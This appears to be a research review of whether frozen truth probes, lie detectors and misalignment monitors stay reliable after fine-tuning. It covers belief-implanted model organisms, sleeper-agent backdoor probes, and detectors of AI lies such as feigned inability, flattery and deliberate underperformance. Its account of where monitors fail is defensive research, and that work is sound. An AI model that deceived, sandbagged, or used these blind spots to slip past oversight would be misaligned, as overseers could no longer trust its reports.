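*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, from October 2026, tests frozen truth probes on organisms with implanted beliefs. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues trained each organism on about 40,000 synthetic documents, such as business letters and news articles. The documents describe an invented company, Nexus Research, whose AI model PRISM-4 has one of four habits, depending on the document set. In one set, PRISM-4 cares strongly about animal welfare, and in another it passes off hard-coded answers to programming problems as real solutions.

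They made every organism in two ways. Direct training starts from the finished chat model. Grafting trains a low-rank adapter on the base model and then adds the weight change to the chat model, so the adapter is never trained on top of the chat model's weights. Both methods implanted the belief. When asked whether Nexus Research and PRISM-4 were real, the organisms gave "real" a probability of about 95% after direct training and 98% after grafting.

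The probe's training data came from four datasets of 400 statements each, half of them true. The datasets cover Spanish-English translations, comparisons of numbers, general facts and facts about cities. To test whether the probe generalised within the original model, Nutter and colleagues fitted it on three datasets and scored it on the fourth, in rotation. The average AUC was 0.947 on Qwen3-14B and 0.966 on Llama-3.3-70B, though the lowest single result on Qwen was 0.615.

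They then applied the frozen probe to each organism, scoring statements as plain text, as in training, and under three conditions closer to real use: no system prompt, a generic system prompt, and a system prompt labelled PRISM-4. The table gives the average AUC over the four organisms of each kind.

| Model | Plain text | No system prompt | Generic prompt | PRISM-4 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
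| Qwen, unmodified | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.975 | 0.966 |
| Qwen, grafted | 0.991 | 0.949 | 0.934 | 0.915 |
| Qwen, direct | 0.980 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.871 |
| Qwen, direct, tagged and amplified | 0.994 | 0.936 | 0.870 | 0.797 |
| Llama, unmodified | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Llama, grafted | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Llama, direct | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.950 | 0.944 |

The fourth row comes from a variant in which every training document began with a tag, a common way to limit side effects. The adapter ran at 1.5 times its trained strength. The probe's AUC was 0.994 on plain text but 0.797 under the PRISM-4 prompt. A recheck that uses only the probe's original text format can miss a large failure in the format that matters.

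The drift varied little between random seeds. For one of the four habits, Nutter and colleagues trained the direct Qwen organism with three seeds, and the AUC without a system prompt was 0.835, 0.842 and 0.827. The choice of documents made more difference. On Llama, direct training for one habit lowered the plain-text AUC to 0.909, while the other three organisms stayed between 0.972 and 0.989. Both organisms built on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 1.000, but only on plain text and for a single habit.

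### Changed belief or drifted instrument

Nutter and colleagues used the probe to measure a side effect. They suspected that model organisms become worse in general at telling real things from invented ones, so they assembled 50 real entities (Marie Curie, penicillin), 49 fictional ones (Sherlock Holmes, Narnia) and 47 that they had made up. The frozen probe scored statements such as "Marie Curie exists in the real world". Its AUC for separating real entities from the others was 0.844 on the unmodified Qwen model, 0.753 on the grafted model and 0.649 on the directly trained model.

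A drifted probe could produce the same numbers in a model whose beliefs had not changed. Nutter and colleagues address this possibility with the statements in the table above, which are unrelated to the entities or the training documents. They infer that the probe works if it still separates the true statements from the false ones.

This is the right kind of check, but it has two weaknesses. First, it seems to reuse statements on which the probe was fitted, since the unmodified model's plain-text AUC of 1.000 matches the figure for the probe's own training statements and exceeds the 0.947 on left-out datasets. Good scores on reused statements are weaker evidence of how the probe performs on new ones. Second, AUC is unaffected by the offset and scale of the probe's scores, but one of the study's main measures, the average gap in estimated probability between real and made-up entities, depends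 on both.

The check also shows some damage, so the useful comparison is between its size and that of the change on the entities. Converting the AUCs to d′ gives the share of separation that each kind of training removed. These shares are approximate because each AUC is already an average over organisms.

| Organisms | Separation lost, unrelated statements | Separation lost, real and invented entities |
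|---|---|---|
| Qwen, grafted | 19–25% | 32% |
| Qwen, direct | 37–38% | 62% |
| Llama, grafted | 3–9% | 6% |
| Llama, direct | 23–26% | 9% |

On Qwen, the entities lost more separation than the unrelated statements did, as expected if the model had partly stopped distinguishing real things from invented ones and the probe had also drifted. On Llama after direct training, the unrelated statements lost more. The probe's ranking of the entities there shows no sign of a changed belief, even though the average probability in the model's own answers that a made-up entity is real rose from about 21% to 71%.

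The probability gap on Llama nevertheless fell from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points. Since the ranking hardly changed, most of this fall must come from compressed or shifted scores. A reader who saw only the gap would conclude that Llama had lost most of its internal ability to tell real things from made-up ones.

Qwen's scores give a similar reason for caution. After direct training, the probe's average probability for real entities such as Mount Everest dropped from 76% to 60%, while made-up entities rose only from 45% to 50%. But when Nutter and colleagues sampled answers from the same organisms, 98.5% of those a second model could classify still treated the real entities as real. The drop more likely comes from the probe, an inference that is possible only because the researchers knew that the training documents gave the model no reason to doubt these entities.

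When a probe is tested on claims that training targeted, this kind of control cannot show whether a low score is an error. That depends on whether the probe should track what is true or what the model believes.

### Displacement as an alarm

Nghiem and colleagues used frozen directions to monitor for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Their monitor measures how far the model as a whole has moved, rather than classifying texts, so it uses as its signal the same offset that makes a classifier's threshold inaccurate.

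They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. The difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction d. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral questions through the model every ten steps and averaged the activations at the last input token. If that average is h̄₀ before training and h̄ₖ at checkpoint k, the displacement along a trait is

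(h̄ₖ − h̄₀)·d / |h̄₀|

The seven displacements form a profile for each checkpoint. For each model, a regression fitted on runs with four datasets uses this profile to predict the share of misaligned answers. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if a judge model finds more than 6% of its usable answers misaligned. Each checkpoint gives one answer to each of 72 questions, so the threshold is about five misaligned answers, and labels close to it are noisy.

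On 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, the best version of the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. A version built from seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one built from seven traits unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%. The monitor gave little advance notice, because in 16 of 24 dangerous runs the first checkpoint it flagged was the one at which the behaviour crossed the threshold.

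Most of the displacement in all these runs lay along one shared axis, which accounted for 78.6% of the variance between calibration runs. A simpler alarm that used only the distance along this axis, instead of the profile, missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints, because harmless training also moves a model along the axis.

Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each prompt. They trained every model separately on each set of answers, with the same prompts and settings. After training on the reckless answers, 7.4% to 26.4% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.46% after training on the harmless ones. Yet the harmless training moved LLaMA 72% as far as the reckless training did, and Qwen 65% as far. The full profile still distinguished the two kinds of training, missing 6.2% of dangerous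 checkpoints and flagging 0.9% of safe ones.

### The correction for training step

The problem grew in longer runs. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, for 626 steps, about five times as long as the calibration runs. Misaligned answers stayed under 6% throughout, but an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The models kept moving because training continued, and the alarm could not account for this.

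Their correction to the alarm uses a logistic classifier that takes the distance along the main axis, the number of steps so far, and the distance divided by that number. They calibrated it on the original four datasets and on long harmless runs on another dataset, Bitext, as examples of slow, benign drift. On long runs with risky financial advice, the corrected alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in all four models, and it raised few false alarms on Alpaca in most cases.

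The correction requires extra harmless runs at the new length, with behaviour tests at their checkpoints. It gave no benefit on the short calibration runs, where the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate was 81.4% with the step inputs and 82.3% without them, a difference within the margin of error.

A more serious drawback is that the corrected alarm discards the seven-trait profile, because versions that kept it were less stable on long runs. The profile was what distinguished reckless from harmless answers in the matched experiment. Both versions of that experiment had the same number of steps, so the step inputs could not have helped there. An alarm that treats accumulating distance as normal could also miss a model that becomes misaligned slowly, although the study does not test this.

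The effect of each training step also depends on the training method. Displacement built up over roughly 60 steps with low-rank adapters, but levelled off within ten when Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights. The next table shows how the original seven-trait monitor performed under this and other changes.

| Change from the calibration setting | AUC | Dangerous checkpoints missed at the old threshold |
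|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 1.8% |
| Reworded system prompts for the traits | 0.984 | 8.8% |
| All weights trained instead of an adapter | 0.92–0.93 | 21.5–21.7% |
| New model, Phi-4 14B | 0.992 | 0% |
| New model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.832 | 100% |

In the second and third cases, the ranking held up better than the threshold, as it did for Tsatsos's frozen probes. The monitor failed completely on Qwen 2.5 14B, even though one of the calibration models was its smaller relative, Qwen 2.5 7B. Recalibrating on the 14B model's runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not fix that.

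The trait names may also be misleading. A monitor that used only the honesty direction missed 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, almost as few as the full set. It evidently detects something broader than honesty, because the dangerous runs involved several kinds of bad advice. Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the seven directions as a joint coordinate system. A large displacement on the honesty axis is therefore not enough to conclude that a model has "lost honesty".

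### Dishonesty or the loaded adapter

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, from May 2026, sets an easier task than the monitor's, which was to predict behaviour. Vahideh Zolfaghari trained two low-rank adapters for each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and one on plausible wrong answers, and used fresh probes to classify which of the two had produced an activation. The probes reached near-perfect AUC, but they could have done so without detecting dishonesty, because the two adapters are different networks and a probe might only distinguish one network from the other.

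Zolfaghari's own control supports the objection. Adding a low-rank adapter changed the activations so much that a probe could detect it with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on, whatever the adapter had learned. Zolfaghari calls this a fingerprint of the training method. When both the fingerprint and the supposed signal of dishonesty give an AUC of about 1, AUC cannot show whether they are the same. Zolfaghari therefore compared their directions and used measures of separation that do not saturate, and concluded that the two are largely, but not entirely, distinct.

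Even if the probes detect more than the presence of an adapter, they may detect something other than dishonesty. The honest and dishonest examples also contain different answers, so a probe can tell them apart by their text. Several controls rule out the crudest shortcuts, for instance by matching the answers for length. Keeping all examples of a question on the same side of the train-test split lowered AUC by less than 0.007 in most models and by at most 0.019.

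The test on paraphrases of the same questions is more damaging, because AUC fell almost to chance. A probe that detects dishonesty should still work on paraphrases, and presumably so should one that detects the adapter in general. The result suggests that the direction depends on how the questions are phrased, which is also Zolfaghari's interpretation. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that in four of the five models the probes carried over almost unchanged to exam questions from a different benchmark, MMLU. The exam questions may have kept some regularity in the answers or format that the paraphrases broke.

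Zolfaghari also tried to change the models' answers by pushing activations along the direction. A push strong enough to have a measurable effect also disrupted the models' fluency, so the test could not show whether the models use the direction. Zolfaghari claims only to study "synthetic dishonesty", meaning training towards wrong answers, and does not assume that the models still know the right ones. Showing that a probe detects lying would require evidence that they do.

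A frozen probe is calibrated on the original model, so it cannot have learned to recognise either adapter, and none of this counts directly against it. The fingerprint can still shift the probe's scores, however. If the shift appears with every adapter, researchers could mistake it for a change in honesty unless they also score a harmless comparison model.

### An earlier success with sleeper agents

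Much of the optimism about deception probes comes from 2024 work on sleeper agents. These are models with a backdoor that makes them switch from normal to harmful behaviour when a trigger appears in the input. Earlier experiments had found that the backdoor could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. MacDiarmid and colleagues then reported that simple linear probes could tell the harmful state from the normal one with an AUC above 0.99. According to Zolfaghari's summary of the result, they built the probes from general pairs of contrasting statements, without information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

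This design avoids two of the problems with paired adapters. Both states occur in the same network, so a probe cannot separate them by detecting a constant trace of training. A probe trained without examples of the trigger also cannot have memorised it.

It is unclear how much the sleeper-agent result depends on the backdoor. Training taught these models to switch sharply between two modes, and a switch that controls so much of the output may be unusually easy to detect. A model that is slightly dishonest in some answers, for various reasons, might have no such switch. The result is good evidence that linear probes can detect a deliberately installed state of this kind, but rather weak evidence that they can detect deception nobody installed.

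### Detectors that fail before the model changes

Later tests on a wider range of lies were less encouraging. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, August 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They first asked a model a question neutrally to record what it seemed to believe, then asked again under pressure, for instance by having it act as a company's spokesperson. They treated the second answer as a candidate lie if it contradicted the first. The twelve settings included factual lies, false claims of inability, flattery of the user's opinions and invented explanations for an answer.

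Hopkins and colleagues tested a question-based probe rather than a classifier on activations. The probe appends a question such as "Did you lie?" to the transcript and scores the model's one-letter answer. They used low-rank adapters to train Gemma 3 models to answer this question correctly, with about 5,000 examples from half of the lie types. On those types, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without the training.

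Here the detector loses most of its advantage because it is applied to a new kind of lie, not because a monitored model was trained further. If someone had calibrated it on factual lies and then tested it on a fine-tuned model that mostly feigned inability, the low AUC would have looked like damage from fine-tuning.

The detectors seem to have learned surface features of the lies in their training data. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did. Training on cases where a model denied being able to read pictures made of text characters helped with cases where it deliberately played bad chess, and both involve claims of inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Combining several training datasets did not solve the transfer problem, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

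Some of the failure could also come from incorrect labels. A second review by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels, and 46% in one of the flattery settings. A model playing a spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in that role, so its answer may contradict its neutral answer without being a lie. When a model invents an explanation, it may have no access to the real cause of its answer, and then training on "Did you lie?" could not teach it to report that cause. Low scores on such cases would partly reflect a bad definition of what is being measured.

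These results may not carry over to activation probes, which have far fewer parameters to fit and may use information that the model cannot report. But Wang and colleagues saw probes for harmful requests fail in a similar way when they used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content and keep the phrasing.

### Why a change of style matters

Sensitivity to surface features is a particular problem after fine-tuning, which often changes how a model writes. If a probe scores the user's request, only the weights differ after fine-tuning, but if it scores the model's own answers, the text differs too. If the fine-tuned model writes shorter answers, hedges less or adopts a persona, a deception probe that partly tracks length, hedging or tone will give different scores to answers that are just as honest as before.

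A more assertive style could raise every score by a similar amount and push honest answers over the threshold, even if the new weights had no effect on the probe. Rerunning the old test set would not reveal this problem, because its answers are still in the old style.

In the belief-grafting study, changing only the format by adding a PRISM-4 system prompt lowered the unmodified Qwen model's AUC from 1.000 to 0.966, a larger drop than grafting caused on plain text. The grafted organisms' AUC under that prompt was lower still, at 0.915. Galichin and colleagues likewise found that chat conversations disturbed their dictionaries more than the chat model's weights did.

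One can separate the effect of changed text from that of changed weights by running the fine-tuned model's answers through the original model and scoring them with the frozen probe, which was calibrated on that model. Any difference from the scores of the original model's own answers must come from the text, because both sets of answers pass through the same weights. Running the fine-tuned model's answers through the fine-tuned model adds the effect of the new weights. The comparison still needs trusted labels for honesty, because the new answers may differ in substance as well as style.

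### How far organisms resemble ordinary fine-tunes

The usual objection to all of this evidence is that model organisms are unusual models. A developer who adapts an assistant for customer service does not train it on 40,000 documents about one fictional company, or only on wrong answers. According to earlier work that Nutter and colleagues review, narrow training on synthetic documents leaves differences in the activations that are trivial to interpret, and can damage a model's capabilities and the consistency of its preferences.

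Their own results strongly support the objection. After direct training, the decisiveness of Qwen's preferences between pairs of items fell from 65 to 33 on a scale from 0 (indifference) to 100 (complete certainty). In another experiment, they gave a Qwen base model their own, smaller round of chat training and then trained it directly on the documents. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 82% to 3%. A developer could learn little about a well-made update from poor probe scores on a model in that condition.

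The same experiment included a more realistic organism, which was trained on the documents before its chat training. It believed in PRISM-4 as firmly as the others did, but its belief in unrelated made-up entities was only 5 percentage points above that of a control model trained without the documents. Much of the confusion in directly trained organisms therefore comes from the order of training and is not a necessary result of the implanted belief. The difference in probe AUC between grafted and direct organisms also supports this conclusion, since both kinds hold the belief.

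Damage from crude training moves activations in ways that an ordinary update might not, so frozen probes probably fail worse on model organisms than they would after an ordinary update. A fresh probe can use the same damage (Zolfaghari's fingerprint is an extreme case) to detect the trained-in trait, so detection is probably easier in organisms than it would be after an ordinary update.

Duan's adapters were routine updates, but they still damaged many frozen probes. A developer can also train on narrow data for commercial reasons, using the same low-rank method as the trait-monitoring study and a similar number of examples. Such a model may resemble the model organisms more than the large distilled models that Tsatsos tested.

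The resemblance is weakest for the deception that probes are meant to catch. All of these model organisms acquired their trait from examples written to produce it. A model that learned to deceive because deception earned reward might represent deception differently, and there would be no list of training documents to check the probe against.

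## Asking the model compared with reading its activations

A fixed question with a scoring rule can fail on a fine-tuned model while activation probes still work, and the reverse can happen too. The question seems to avoid most of the problems above because it has no weights of its own for a rotation of the activations to misalign, and because developers train chat models to answer questions. But its score depends on how the model turns a text into an answer, which fine-tuning changes most directly.

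Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026) made the most direct comparison, scoring the same models' answers and probes on the same d′ scale.

### Putting answers and probes on one scale

Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions, in German, whether a person or an AI had written a text. The base models, which have 4 to 12 billion parameters, are Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Each collection pairs human texts with AI texts on the same subjects. The correct label is available for every text, and a model needs no outside facts to find it.

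Laubrock scored each answer as log P("KI") − log P("Mensch"), using the German words for "AI" and "human", and averaged the score over both orders in which the question can name the options. This gives a graded score even when the answer rarely or never varies, as in the 23 of 36 conditions where the model gave the same word the higher probability for more than 95% of the texts. Laubrock computed the AUC of these scores, with AI texts as the positives, and converted it to d′ with the inverse of the earlier formula for Gaussian scores, d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC). A negative d′ means that human texts tend to score as more AI-like than AI texts do.

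| Texts | Probes | Word counts alone | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | 1.73 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | AUC ≥ 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | AUC ≥ 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The probe column gives medians for fresh probes at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network. The last two columns give averages over the six models, using the same prompt before and after post-training.

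Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), which near chance corresponds to a drop of about 0.1 in AUC. The average fell in all six model families, though by 0.10 or less in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Results for individual combinations of model and text type were much less stable. When Laubrock repeated the test with two other prompts, only 8 of the 18 combinations showed a decline with all three prompts.

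Some models scored well below chance. Post-trained Qwen3 had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.24. A badly placed threshold cannot produce this result, so the differences between AI and human texts in that collection must have led the model toward the wrong answers.

For the chats, Laubrock compared the answers with 34 measurable properties of the messages. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of an AI author, but in this collection they were more typical of the human messages, which students had written. Laubrock suggests that the models may follow an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal, but this explanation cannot be tested directly with the data.

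### The question's own threshold and scale

A fixed question can fail in the same ways as an activation probe. Its natural threshold is a score of zero, where the two answer words are equally probable, but Laubrock found that the classifications at this threshold depended on the prompt. The OLMo 2 base model classified 89% of the chat messages as AI-written when the question named the options in one order, and none when the order was reversed. Order had much less effect after post-training, so a correction for it fitted on the base model would have been wrong for the post-trained model.

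The answer scores also changed in scale. Among texts of the same class, their standard deviation was 0.21 to 0.53 nats (units of natural logarithm) in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 nats in the post-trained ones. A safety margin of 1 nat is therefore at least about 1.9 standard deviations in any of the base models, but may be only about a third of one in a post-trained model. The same change would affect the margin γ that Burns and colleagues added to their "Yes" and "No" scores.

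Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts an AI had written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should shift an ideal judge's score by ln 16, or 2.77 nats, for every text. The base models' scores shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 nats. Scores from five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93 nats, and the shift varied between texts. It also depended on the wording of the sentence that stated the share. If a question happens to hint at how common positive cases are, the hint may therefore have a small effect on the original model and a very large one on the modified model.

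What a question measures can change while d′ barely changes. Laubrock asked the same models whether hotel reviews were genuine. The base models mostly judged by tone and rated positive reviews as more truthful. Tone accounted for 41% to 90% of the variance in their scores, but for only 2% to 32% after post-training in every family except OLMo 3. In OLMo 2, d′ was 0.16 before post-training and 0.17 after, so d′ alone would not have revealed the change.

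### Which probes transferred

Laubrock then trained probes on each base model and tested them on its post-trained version, and vice versa. For probes that used the average activation over the text itself, the average drop in d′ across models was at most 0.15 at any depth. The largest single drop was 0.54, for OLMo 2 on the textbook summaries in the top layers.

This result is partly a ceiling effect. On the textbook summaries, 89% of the probes were already at the highest d′ that the number of texts allows, and a probe at that maximum can lose some separation without its measured d′ dropping. The chat messages are a better test because the probes scored below the maximum on them. The largest loss there was 0.16, from a starting d′ of at least 1.30.

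Transfer was much worse at the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms. In the upper third of the network, the probes lost 0.7 to 1.9 d′ on average, depending on the text type, though most still ranked the texts better than chance. Newly trained probes at this position also did somewhat worse on several post-trained models than on their base models, so some of the information there was lost or became harder for a linear classifier to use. The largest drop was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries.

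Laubrock's probes were only partly frozen. Before applying the old weights, Laubrock standardised each model's activations with that model's own means and standard deviations. This removes offsets and changes of scale in single coordinates, so the test measures only whether the probe's direction still works.

The difference between positions may help explain why Tsatsos's harmful-request probes kept their AUC, since they averaged over tokens of the request itself. A probe on the tokens after the user's text is closer to the part of the computation that post-training reorganised here.

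### When fine-tuning repaired the answers

Post-training can also improve an answer without making the information easier to decode. The authorship texts are private or under copyright, so Laubrock repeated the analysis on public statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", half of them true. With 748 pairs, the highest d′ the method can give is 4.54.

| Model | Fresh probe, base | Fresh probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
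|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

In four families, a linear classifier could perfectly decode information that the base model's answers used poorly, and post-training closed most or all of this gap. The base models in the other two families had no such gap. Post-training changed little on affirmative statements about assorted facts, where the answers were already nearly as good as the probes. The Gemma 3 base models put about a quarter or less of their probability on the words "True" and "False", so their scores are less reliable.

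Another test shows how a truth probe can mislead on such statements. Laubrock trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and applied them to negated ones in the same model. On the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes ranked the negated statements backwards, with d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. They evidently responded to whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, probes trained in the same way reached +0.69 and +3.05. A tester whose examples include negations could easily attribute this improvement to a better probe, although it came from a change in the model.

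### Changing activations and exchanging layers

To find out what the answers depend on, and not only what a classifier can decode, Laubrock intervened in the computation itself.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activation to see how its answer changes. Laubrock took the difference between the average activations for true and false negated statements, then shifted the last token's activation along that difference by two standard deviations in each direction. Shifting towards "true" raised the score for "True" by 0.36 nats in the fine-tuned version of Apertus and 1.07 nats in that of OLMo 2, more than shifts along control directions did. It had no clear effect in the base versions. The probes performed perfectly in all four models, so they could not have revealed this difference between the base and fine-tuned versions.

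Laubrock treats the result only as a consistency check. The model computes its answer from the activation at the last token. If that computation is roughly linear, moving the activation from one class average to the other must reproduce the difference already visible in the answers. Steering at an earlier position would be an independent test, but Laubrock did not try it.

Activation patching compares two checkpoints on the same prompt. The researcher runs one checkpoint, the donor, and stores its activations, then runs the other, the recipient. At one layer, the researcher replaces the recipient's activations at selected tokens, such as those of the text, with the donor's. The recipient's later layers compute an answer from the mixture. If the answer becomes like the donor's, the replaced activations carried the difference between the two checkpoints. The table shows results at layer 16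 of 32 for base models and their versions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Recipient | Judgment | Before patching | Donor's activations at the text | Donor's activations after the text | Donor itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base | Authorship, textbooks | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 | −0.04 |
| Apertus, SFT | Authorship, textbooks | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| OLMo 2, base | Negated statements | 0.63 | 1.51 | 3.26 | 3.20 |
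| OLMo 2, SFT | Negated statements | 3.20 | No effect | 1.07 | 0.63 |

By the middle of the network, the difference lay mostly at the tokens after the text, which hold the question or the cue for the answer. In lower layers, the results varied by model. At layer 12 of OLMo 2, replacing only the base model's activations for the negated statement with those of the fine-tuned model transferred 82% of the repair. The base model's upper layers could use the new representation without further training. In Apertus, the same replacement transferred at most 23%. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, but a probe at the last token did not reveal the change because its score was perfect both before and after fine-tuning.

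Patching is limited too, because it shows where the difference is at a given layer but not which computation produced it. Tokens after the text already contain information from the text, added in lower layers, and a patch copies all of it.

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and passes the activations across unchanged. This works because both checkpoints started from the same weights. On the textbook summaries, when Apertus took its first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned model, d′ was 0.59, no worse than the base model's 0.43. When the first 8 came from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, d′ was −0.50. The fine-tuned lower layers alone were enough to produce the decline, which would be unexpected if fine-tuning had changed only how the final layers word an answer. For negated statements,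 the recovery depended mainly on layers 9 to 16.

The hybrid results should be interpreted cautiously. The −0.50 is clearly worse than the fine-tuned model's −0.04, so the combination produced an effect that neither parent model shows. When Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on a judgment that training had barely changed, they stayed close to their parents. But the models were good at that judgment, while their authorship answers were near chance, so a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts. Stitching shows which layers' weights are enough to produce a change, even if the original change arose elsewhere.

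### Two thousand added judgments

Laubrock suspected that the training data explained why supervised fine-tuning improved one kind of answer and harmed another. The fine-tuning set of OLMo 2 contains 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but a search found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of the original conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of German news articles. The authorship labels were correct in one condition and random in another. The table gives the d′ of the answers.

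| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels made the model's answers far better on three kinds of text but worse than chance on the chats. A fresh probe still reached a d′ of 1.32 on the chats, compared with 1.42 before training, so the model still had the relevant information. But the signs of AI authorship in news articles point to human authorship in chat messages. A probe trained on news in the base model also ranked the chats backwards. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. Classifiers that used only words or only characters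 had lower correlations with the correct-label models' answers, at 0.32 and 0.43, so training seems to have connected the answer to features that the base model already represented.

This experiment also shows that a probe can lose accuracy when behaviour hardly changes. On the newspaper segments, the model's answers were no better after training on random labels than after training with no added judgments. But probes at the last token (the answer position) lost 0.86 d′ in the upper layers when moved between the base model and the one trained on random labels, compared with 0.22 d′ when no judgments were added. Probes on the text lost at most 0.02 d′. A probe's failure at the last token is therefore poor evidence that the model's judgments have changed.

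Adding the labels showed that a small training signal can determine which answer the model gives. It did not explain why the developers' own post-training made the authorship answers worse, because fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that decline. Those conversations were about 2% of the original data, and Laubrock trained low-rank adapters instead of all the weights.

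### Fast suppression and slow drift

Laubrock compared models at a few fixed stages. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how quickly answers and representations change within one training run, and found that answers changed orders of magnitude sooner than representations.

Luo and colleagues used an artificial language in which each 16-token sequence grows from a single symbol. The symbol expands into two others, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels. In the main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, comparable to synonyms. They trained small transformers on the full language, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six expansions. The models soon almost stopped producing the other three, which had made up half of their output.

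The researchers tested whether the models still understood the deleted expansions by replacing a permitted expansion in the input with a deleted synonym and comparing the resulting activations. The activations stayed nearly identical long after the models had stopped producing the deleted expansions. The models could also still use deleted expansions earlier in a sequence to predict how it would continue. The activations diverged and these predictions got worse only much later.

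Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to how weight updates add up. Adam, the optimiser they used, makes each update about as large as the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If successive updates point the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their signs are random, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Their measurements at three learning rates fit this pattern, with 1/η for the suppression of behaviour and 1/η² for the decay of representations. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take ten times as many steps and decay a hundred times as many.

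A further test supports the role of noise. The researchers changed the loss to stop penalising tokens that were already very improbable, which removed the steady pressure against the deleted forms, but the representations decayed on the same schedule. Pulling the weights back towards their pre-trained values delayed or prevented the decay without undoing the change in behaviour.

The most useful experiment for a question-based probe is one on prompting. Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models the first half of a sequence, which contained deleted forms, and let them complete it. The models interpreted the first half correctly but completed it almost entirely with permitted forms. Someone trying to elicit the old rules would have concluded that they were gone, but the activations showed that the models still recognised them.

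All of these measurements compare two inputs within the same checkpoint, so they indicate how well a probe newly trained on that checkpoint would work. A frozen probe could fail much earlier if the representation rotates but keeps the same distinctions, as happened in Dingeto's runs. How long information survives probably also depends on why the model has it. Dingeto's extra training objective had made some content easy to decode, and that content soon faded without the objective.

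The evidence from natural language is weaker. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on mixed English and French text, then on English alone. It stopped writing French before step 100, and its representations of French sentences deteriorated after about step 100, so the gap was far narrower than in the artificial language. The same was true for English and Turkish. In two code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, a similar gap appeared only in limited cases. Nobody has shown how long the slow phase would take in a large chat model.

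### When lost coherence counts as lost safety

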